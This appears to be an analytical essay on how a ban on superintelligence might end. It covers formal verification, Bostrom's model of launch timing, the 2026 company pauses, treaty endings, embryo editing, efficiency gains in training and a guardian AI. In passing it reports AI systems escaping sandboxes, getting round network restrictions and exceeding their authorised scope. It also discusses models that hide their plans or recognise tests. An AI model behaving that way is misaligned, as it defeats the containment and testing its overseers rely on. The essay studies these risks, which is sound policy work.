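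More recently, in 2022, ARC researchers set out how to make formal estimates that assume quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. In 2024 they tried to estimate the chance of very rare outputs from small language models. The more theoretical methods, which extrapolated from a model's internal activity, did better than random testing but worse than tests that deliberately searched for inputs likely to produce the output.

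Guaranteed safe AI builds on the older practice of formal verification, which uses proofs to check software and hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose creators put enormous effort into proving important properties of its code. Extending this to advanced AI is still mostly a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight possible applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Researchers had already solved simple cases of code translation, but the climate proposal was only an outline.

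Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do much of the work of writing verified code and proofs. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which makes this part of the plan more plausible. But a better prover does not by itself show whether the world model is accurate or the specification covers every important harm. In 2026 Finke wrote that many AI developers still treat provably safe AI as intractable.

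### Theory that makes the first test safer

Theory could also make the first test less dangerous without replacing it. This is a more modest aim, and the evidence for it is better.

Theorists could begin with the sandbox, which is much simpler than the AI inside it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the requirement that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working after a set time, work only in one place, or shut down on a remote command. They think such components may be feasible even if the most ambitious parts of their programme are not. Verified network controls might have prevented some of the escapes of 2026, which came partly from faulty settings. But they would not stop an AI from persuading a staff member to help it.

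A short test is also easier to certify than permanent use. The world model in the example above was good enough for a thousand steps but not for a million. Researchers could run the system for a thousand steps, shut it down, and study the results before deciding whether to continue. Harm from those steps could still appear after the shutdown, so the proof would have to cover delayed effects too.

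Theory might also let people learn more from each test. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a rigorous account of how neural networks generalise would justify applying results from a limited set of tests to a broader range of situations. A theory of how a laboratory's safeguards work could show whether they fail independently, which would be hard to learn by waiting for two to fail at once.

Even modest improvements to a test could matter. In the earlier worked example, cutting the rate of false passes from 10% to 5% made the test worth running. Theory used this way is closer to stockpile stewardship, which makes old nuclear tests more informative, than to a proof that needs no tests. Someone must still build the system, so this use of theory supports a licensed exemption and does not refute premise 2.

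### Would the ban forbid the theory?

A theory good enough to certify a superintelligence as safe might also explain how to build one. MIRI faced this problem years before its staff drafted a ban. In 2018, it decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared that some results could speed up AI development.

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the agreement. It judges research by what it would lead to and has no exemption for alignment theory. A result that showed how to train a general-purpose AI with far less computing power would therefore be restricted even if the theorist's motive was safety. A theorem would not be restricted just because it was about superintelligence.

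Critch's theorem would probably be allowed, since it is hard to see how anyone could use it to train a better model. Formal explanations of neural networks are less certain to be allowed, because someone who understood exactly why a network worked might be able to build a cheaper one. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could be at even greater risk of being banned. They want AI to extract useful algorithms from neural networks and turn them into efficient, verified code. If that succeeded for a powerful model, it could be a new way to make advanced AI. The notes to Article VIII say the restrictions may extend beyond machine learning to any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, including older methods based on explicit rules.

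The ban might also cover the AI that would write the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one that works only with mathematics and computer science, and so learns little about the outside world. Article VIII permits research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, so a theorem prover might qualify. But their plan relies on language models and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), and a better way to train an AI to do mathematics might also produce a better general-purpose AI, so the draft's Research Controls division would have to decide whether to allow the work.

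The division's decision would matter most for publication. If it prohibited a safety proof, the scientific consensus that might end the ban would have to form among the few people allowed to read the proof. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. Their draft also requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted knowledge, which a theorist who found a dangerous shortcut could use.

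Guaranteed safe AI may be the approach least affected by secrecy, because its components can be separated. Governments could publish the specification and much of the world model, where the most serious errors are likely to be, while keeping the AI's design secret. Each government could then run its own proof checker. A proof that a particular output is safe need not reveal the design, although a proof about the AI's internal code might.

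A strict rule would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some alternative approaches to AI, and that intelligence agencies might not notice them. The rule could therefore deter honest alignment theorists more effectively than people working in secret. The compute limits would still offer some protection, but not against an idea that removed the need for a large model.

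Drafters could reduce the problem by classifying alignment theory as controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, unless the division specifically prohibits a result. Theorists could then work and share findings with approved reviewers, although some would lose the freedom to publish. The division would be most tempted to prohibit a theory that explained how a superintelligence would work, but governments would also find such a theory most useful in deciding whether to lift the ban.

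## Would it be better to pause only once the system exists?

If a ban began after developers had built the target system, it could forbid further development and release while allowing alignment researchers to run the experiments they need on that system. Premise 3 would then no longer cause a deadlock. Some critics of an early ban therefore want governments to wait until the system exists, and others use similar reasoning to oppose any ban.

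### Alignment research without feedback

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against an early pause. People almost never get a complex system right on the first try, she wrote, so they watch what it does, correct it and try again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would break this feedback loop, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models they could already align fairly well. She expected the field to stall, and attractive but false theories to become orthodox because no experiment could refute them.

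Belrose was also more optimistic than supporters of a ban about correcting later models. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Parents can't do anything like this to a child's brain, yet they usually bring up decent people. She thought training would almost certainly weaken a secret murderous plan, because training favours simple solutions and such a plan does nothing to earn human approval. But a model that hid its plan and behaved well would earn the same approval, so her argument depends heavily on whether honesty is the simpler solution.

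A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles about every two and a half years. If governments paused AI software but not chip-making, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and their next model might be far ahead of anything researchers had studied. MIRI's draft would avoid some of this jump by restricting chip research too. However, Belrose opposes even a well-enforced worldwide pause because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

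Events since 2023 support part of her argument. GPT-4 was probably too weak to produce anything like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so a pause at its level would have kept researchers from seeing that failure. But the attack is also evidence against her view that alignment was going well, and some of the harm fell on an outside company.

### Stopping when a test says so

A conditional pause is a compromise between an immediate ban and no ban. Developers continue until a model shows a dangerous ability in an agreed test, then stop until they can show they have dealt with the danger. For example, they might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running without help, and the pause might begin once the model can do 80% of the necessary subtasks 80% of the time.

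Supporters of waiting point out that researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause began. Governments might also agree to it more easily, since nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. And if evidence of danger makes people more willing to stop, a pause that starts later might last longer.

Setting the trigger for such a pause is difficult. Suppose AI becomes uncontrollable at a capability score of 100, and tests can underestimate a model's score by up to 20 points. Developers must then stop at a measured score of 80, and if the target system would score 150, researchers still have to extrapolate a long way from the models they can study. With tests accurate to within 5 points, developers could safely go on to 95. Better tests would therefore narrow the gap, but a cautious trigger would still start the pause before the target system exists, so researchers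 would face the same bootstrapping problem at a higher level of capability.

In reality, nobody knows which score is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so they would rather set conservative limits now than risk passing that point. A model that had passed it would also need the more invasive controls on use discussed earlier. During the wait, AI chips would spread to more places and governments might build secret facilities, which would weaken the inspections that a later ban relied on.

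### Bostrom's two phases

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for stopping late. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence today or never, launching would increase people's life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

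Developers can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version of Bostrom's calculation, launching after *t* years gives a person an expected

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

years of life. Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *p*(*t*) is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The first term counts the years before launch and the second counts those after it. If safety research reduces *p* at a continuous rate *r*, waiting is worthwhile only while

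*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk of failure is 20% and a year of research would cut it to 19%. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, so most people would live longer on average if developers launched immediately.

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, no system is ready to launch, so researchers work on weaker systems and on theory. Phase 2 begins when the system exists. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can examine the system itself, watch for failures while slowly increasing its capabilities, and use it to help with their work. Progress slows as they solve the easier problems, and he divides Phase 2 into four parts to represent this.

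The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give each part a length and a rate of progress. The last column below comes from putting those rates into the simple formula.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Fall in risk per year | Waiting pays only if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 32% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | 54% |

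In some of his scenarios, the risk falls by 10% a year in phase 2c, which lowers the threshold for that phase to 19%. Phase 1 lasts between 0 and 20 years, with progress of 5% or 10% a year.

In his full version, Bostrom also counts future years for less than present ones, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good, and assumes people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The simple thresholds still reproduce his results for a system that already exists. He finds that developers should launch at once if the initial risk is 1%, after 3.6 months if it is 5%, after 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and after 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. These pauses end exactly when 2a, 2b and 2c do, so their lengths depend heavily on how long he assumed each part would last.

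The pauses also leave a lot of risk. A system that initially had a 50% chance of killing everyone would still have about a 26% chance of doing so when developers launched it 1.3 years later.

The next table shows his results when the system would normally take five years to build and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. In the last column, developers can also build the system sooner. All times are measured from today.

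| Risk of launching today | Best launch date if Phase 1 takes five years | Best launch date if Phase 1 can be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |

In the first two rows, developers would ideally skip Phase 1 and pause as soon as they had the system. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a risk of 80%, speeding up brings no benefit.

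### How much depends on the early burst?

Bostrom assumes an early burst of safety progress. His reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly the risk from a superintelligence falls once researchers have one. At his rates, phases 2a and 2b together cut the risk by 48% in 1.3 years. Phase 1 research would need about six years to cut it as much if it reduced the risk by 10% a year, and almost 13 years at 5%.

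Suppose having the system did not help at all, and the risk kept falling by only 5% a year. By the simple formula, a pause would then be worthwhile only if the risk was above 32%. Below that, the calculation would still favour hurrying, but only because people die while they wait. It would no longer give alignment researchers a reason to want the system sooner.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked quickly on a stronger model, which gives some support to the idea of a burst. But progress might be much slower on failures that researchers do not know how to measure.

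Bostrom's calculation also treats the system as harmless until its developers launch it, so it leaves out the danger of a containment failure during Phase 2. He comes closest to including it in a variant where everyone's annual risk of dying doubles once the system exists. In that variant, if the system exists today and has an initial risk of 20%, the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But for a government that has not yet let anyone build the system, the same danger is a reason to stay in Phase 1 longer.

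### Launching on the results of tests

Bostrom next drops the assumption that the developers know how dangerous their system is. At the start of Phase 2, the risk of launching is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. If the risk at that moment is *r*, the system fails the test with probability *r*.

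The developers update their beliefs after each test. They multiply the probability of each possible risk level by its value of 1 − *r* after a pass, or by its value of *r* after a failure. They then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. They launch once the expected benefit of more safety work and testing no longer justifies the delay.

At the rates in the first table, researchers would run only two tests in the first 1.3 years and two more by the end of 2c. A system that began with a 99% risk would have about an 8% chance of passing the first two. The benefits of testing are therefore modest. When Phase 1 lasts five years, with progress of 10% a year, tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delay the launch by about a year and a half. When the system already exists and the risk falls by 10% a year in 2c, tests make the average launch two years earlier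 and slightly increase the risk.

These tests are crude, but a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail them. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, an unsafe system had a fixed chance of passing, however dangerous it was. A system that recognised the tests might pass all of them. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

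### Whose lives count?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations for later work. This omission makes a large difference, because human extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

Suppose instead that all that matters is whether humanity survives, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year. If a system that already exists again starts with a 50% risk, and that risk falls at the rates in the first table, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI drops below about 5%. That takes roughly 78 years, compared with Bostrom's answer of 1.3 years for the same system.

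In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises this restriction. He also thinks Bostrom gives too much weight to people's well-being and too little to what they want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

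Bostrom does consider how interests differ among people now alive. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy would. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would also favour launching sooner. But his analysis concerns what would benefit each group, whereas Häggström objects that nobody has asked them.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he has since said that he would not endorse its moral stance all things considered. Häggström finds this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for hurrying and then disown it when people object. He worries that policymakers will take the conclusion literally. Working out what a moral view implies is legitimate, but a government that cares about future generations can't use Bostrom's tables to decide how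 long to pause.

### Could anyone stop in time?

The easiest late pause to arrange is for the leading developer to stop and use up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That would be long enough for 2a, which lasts 3.6 months, but not for all of 2b.

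A longer pause would need cooperation between rivals. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. But researchers would still need computing power to study the new system, so the agreement would have to leave them enough elsewhere.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. A late pause could go on for too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date came, they might decide to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over the timing.

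### What the companies stopped in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work on powerful systems they had already built, though nobody has yet paused after building a superintelligence.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls but allowed other work on the model to continue, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

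On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking ability, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Crossing the threshold changed who could use the model and how, but did not prevent its release. Supporters of conditional pauses want a threshold to do more than restrict access.

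After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

OpenAI paused much more of its work in September. Press Trust of India quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, after an agent got around a network restriction. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

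OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is good evidence for part of Bostrom's argument, since developers found a serious fault by studying the real system and changed their plans in response.

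The pauses fit his Phase 2 less well in other respects. He expects researchers to use a pause for testing, but both companies stopped some evaluations along with training because evaluations had caused some of the accidents. Banning a model from using tools also makes it hard to study how it behaves when it works alone. If a more capable system were even more dangerous to study, its developers might have to give up much of the early burst of progress to contain it.

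OpenAI's stated reason for resuming was also about safeguards. Better safeguards might make it safe to keep studying a model, but they would not show that it was aligned. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether OpenAI's confidence was justified.

Competitors did not all stop together. Google announced a new frontier model within a week of OpenAI's September pause, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). Anthropic had already weakened its own promise to pause in February. It no longer promises to stop when it lacks adequate safeguards if it also lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

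The companies showed that they could stop briefly without a law or treaty. But OpenAI's two-week pause in August was only about an eighth as long as 2a, and a developer that waited until the end of 2b would have to hold back for almost sixteen months.

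## What could end a ban whose safety conditions stay unmet?

Governments rarely specify in a treaty what would count as success. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their clauses on ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Several of these treaties have ended anyway. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired after a ten-year term and one five-year extension. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. By contrast, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a 25-year term and then extended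 it indefinitely in 1995.

Nobody had to show that nuclear weapons had become safe before making these decisions. An AI ban could likewise end without evidence from the target system. Even if the ban had no termination clause, its members could cancel it by unanimous consent under the general law of treaties. That law also lets a state leave, in narrow cases, after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

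### Deadlines, withdrawal and expert judgement

Finke rates possible endings for an agreement that limits training compute, assuming that China and the NATO countries sign it and some weaker states don't. Finke uses four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately an ending tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves each state, how easily everyone can verify that its terms have been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

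| Ending | Accuracy | National freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

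A fixed time limit avoids the bootstrapping problem because it makes premise 1 false. The ban ends on the chosen date whether or not anyone has shown that alignment works. It may therefore end while AI is still dangerous. Finke adds that companies confident of the date could spend the last years of the ban preparing to build quickly.

Most fixed limits allow governments to vote on an extension, and premise 1 applies again if they will let the ban lapse only on proof of safety. The default then matters a great deal, because if overriding it takes a unanimous vote, a single government can end a ban that lapses by default or preserve one that continues by default.

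Withdrawal also avoids the need for proof, but it adds nothing to what a state knows about alignment. A state would probably withdraw because it feared a rival. Finke imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal to give members time to respond. MIRI's draft sets the notice at twelve months.

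Expert judgement gets the highest rating for accuracy, but it mainly moves the decision to other people. Governments might ask a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the ban. Its members would have the same results from permitted systems as everyone else, but they might interpret them better than politicians and could conclude that premise 2 is false. If premise 2 is true, an honest council would have to keep refusing or rely on a guess.

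A more specific test would be easier to apply, but not necessarily more reliable. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none did so on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had treated the first result as a pass, they would have relaxed the ban too soon.

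Waiting for a period without AI-related incidents has a similar weakness, since the incidents would involve permitted systems. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so governments would have to decide how low the number must be to lift the ban. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also deliberately cause an incident.

### Five years to choose the conditions

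Finke recommends a combination of these endings. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

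Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they had agreed on limits to protect it. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would apply limits on AI immediately and leave only the safety conditions for later.

After this five-year delay, the organisation would know whether alignment research on permitted systems was still advancing or had stalled, which drafters writing conditions today would have to guess. That knowledge bears directly on premise 2. But the organisation still could not observe the target system. If research had stalled, the organisation would have to propose a licensed exemption, accept weaker evidence, or set a condition that nobody could meet.

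The deadline also gives a government eager to build superintelligence a reason to reject every proposed condition and wait. The ban could end within seven years if members cannot agree, but it may become permanent if they accept an impossible condition. Finke gives members the final decision so that the organisation cannot impose conditions that are too strict or too lax, but this also lets a determined member block agreement. One suggested variation would let an agreed subset of members decide.

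### Making researchers more capable

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to end the ban by making the people who judge the evidence smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and expect a design to work only when it would. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's alignment researchers are no better at telling real understanding from the feeling of it than medieval alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold.

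The plan needs many enhanced researchers working for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say its success is very uncertain, and they want people to investigate several other routes.

Current biotechnology is far from producing such researchers. Some companies screen embryos for IQ, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), but the benefit is small. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates 100,000 families that each choose whichever of ten embryos has the best genetic score. Even with the most accurate genetic score that sibling data seemed to allow, the gain was about 6 IQ points, which is less than the 8 points by which a person's IQ score typically changes on a retest a month later.

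That simulation assumed genetic scores could account for 14% of the variation in IQ. If a better score accounted for 20%, the gain would rise to only about 7 points. Choosing from more embryos doesn't help much either, because doubling the gain would take about 1,000 embryos.

Much larger gains would probably require repeated rounds of selection in a laboratory or editing many genes at once. Repeated selection depends on growing eggs and sperm from other cells, which scientists have done in mice but not in humans, according to *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). Gene editing is also at an early stage. Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing ways to correct disease-causing mutations in stem cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says she is only interested in helping people have healthy children.

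Others are more openly interested in intelligence. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a three-day meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and make people smarter. A co-founder of the nonprofit that organised the meeting has ties to the rationalist community, many of whose members worry about AI.

Using embryo editing to escape an AI ban would run into another ban with a similar problem. American law prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create babies from edited embryos. Tie hopes that laboratory data will persuade Congress to change the law. Tests on cells can show whether an edit changed the intended gene, but learning whether edited people stay healthy would require following edited children, and perhaps their descendants. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited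 babies in 2018, before anyone could know whether the method was safe, and went to prison for three years.

Even with legal permission, results would take decades. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* estimates 15 to 30 years to develop the technology on a large scale and at least 20 more for the children to grow up. Including the research itself, the total is at least 40 to 50 years. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, links to an argument that gene editing could significantly raise an adult's intelligence, and to speculation about connecting brains to computers.

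The sceptical essay also argues that enhanced people would themselves need aligning. Unlike an AI, a person can't be copied, restored to an earlier version or retrained. But the essay describes millions of enhanced people on whom everyone else comes to depend, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a much more limited change, in which visibly kind people become modestly smarter and work in a well-designed institution. They expect these people to keep ordinary human emotions and motives, though they accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

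Researchers with enhanced intelligence might still need experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that even Einstein, who worked out general relativity from few clues, had some evidence. A more intelligent person can learn more from the same data, but can't use it to choose between two theories that predict it equally well. If a trustworthy AI and a deceptive one behave alike at every capability level the ban permits, researchers would have to find a difference in how they work internally or test a more capable system.

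Even if smarter people could not solve alignment, they might be better at recognising that they did not know how. That would help governments avoid a disaster, but it would also keep the ban in place. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, even without solving alignment, smarter people could speed up medicine and other sciences, so the world would lose less by going without superintelligence.

### Should a ban last forever?

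Opponents of an indefinite pause argue that moratoriums tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA after a seven-month moratorium. But Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 led to a decision to close every nuclear plant in the country.

They expect an AI pause to become harder to lift over time because nobody can strictly prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. The build-up of computing power that worried Belrose would also make lifting the pause look more frightening every year. People who wanted to protect their jobs might defend the ban for reasons unrelated to alignment. But even an entrenched ban can end. The American ban on supersonic flight over land had been in force for half a century when a president ordered its repeal.

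The same critics worry that enforcing an AI ban for many decades could require something close to a world government, with intrusive surveillance that damaged political life even after the ban ended. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because a country can gain by refusing to cooperate, and a country that secretly built advanced AI might gain far more. While the ban lasted, people would go without medical advances that AI might have brought, and some other disaster might destroy humanity.

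Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but they think unrestricted development is a greater threat to freedom. They suggest that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse of the ban through shared control, narrow powers and openness. These protections seem easier to maintain while inspectors only have to watch large data centres.

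Some people would keep certain systems banned even with evidence that alignment methods worked. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and favors powerful tools that people can control. Many of the dangers he describes, such as a few companies absorbing most economic activity, would remain even if developers solved alignment.

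Aguirre writes, though, that humanity might eventually choose to build such systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. This is less absolute than the position Finke attributes to an earlier version of the essay. It also again raises the question of where that understanding would come from.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a strict ban now but reject a permanent one. They doubt it could last, and they write on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that it would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. They would consider it a poor choice even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

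### How cheaper training wears down a ban

A limit on training compute weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency grows threefold each year, and Carlsmith's figure comes to about 2.8-fold.

To keep the same control over what people can build, governments would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the draft's allowance of 16 H100 chips would fall to a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

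Suppose governments leave the allowance at 16 chips. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that training the target system would take 10^28 operations with the methods known when the ban begins. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so training would have to become 20,000 times more efficient before they could do it. If the required computation falls by a factor *g* each year, this takes

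*t* = ln(20,000) / ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Until 16 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 24 years | 31 years |
| 2-fold | 14 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 9 years | 12 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 6 years |

These dates are not forecasts, because the threefold estimate comes from training existing language models, and the trend may not extend to a system nobody has built. Sixteen chips might also lack the memory to train it. But the table shows why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute. Slowing the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold would make the limit last 15 years longer. The limit would still fail well before a 45-year programme to enhance human researchers finished, unless governments slowed the gain further, to about 25% a year.

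Progress could also be sudden. Another advance as large as the transformer would shorten the time the limit stays effective by about two years, perhaps with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computation that the limit would have little effect.

Alignment research might make AI training more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people studying how current models work internally would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it. If they are right, some of the research meant to end the ban safely could cause the ban to fail before AI can be aligned.

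A ban that fails this way doesn't need to satisfy premise 1, but this is probably the worst ending, since the first superintelligence might come from whoever was most willing to break the rules. Governments could agree in advance on what to do once inspectors can no longer keep up, such as starting the joint project while they still have an advantage over anyone working in secret.

### The same endings under a guardian

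Governments can correct a badly chosen ending to the ban by renegotiating it. Each ending would work differently if a guardian that nobody could overrule enforced the ban.

| Ending | Ban run by governments | Guardian that nobody can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Members can extend the ban or end it early | The ban ends on that date, however dangerous AI still is |
| Withdrawal | A state can leave and face the consequences | No state can leave unless the designers allowed it |
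| Expert judgement | Members can replace the experts or ignore them | Whoever controls the experts controls the ban |
| Conditions specified later | Members negotiate them | The guardian must accept new instructions |
| Enhanced researchers | Members can decide to trust them | Their judgement counts only if the original instructions allow it |
| Cheaper training | The ban gradually fails | The guardian monitors smaller and smaller computers |

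A guardian could end the ban on a fixed date without judging anything about alignment, as Goertzel's Nanny would after 200 years. But the designers would have to choose the date before they knew how the research would go.

Letting people specify the conditions later would be more flexible, but the guardian would no longer be beyond anyone's control. Those people could end the ban immediately by writing a condition that is easy to meet. Designers might guard against this by requiring every government to agree, as the law of treaties does for ending a treaty by consent. But then a single government could keep the ban in force forever, and the others could not escape it by withdrawing.

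The biggest difference is that a human inspectorate would eventually lose track of small computers as training came to need less computation, while a guardian with worldwide surveillance might not. After ten years at the threefold rate, a training run would need only about 1/59,000 as much computation to produce the same capability. To keep enforcing what began as a limit of 10^24 operations, the guardian would have to block runs that one H100 chip could finish in less than five hours. Unless instructed to stop, it would keep extending the ban into ordinary computing.
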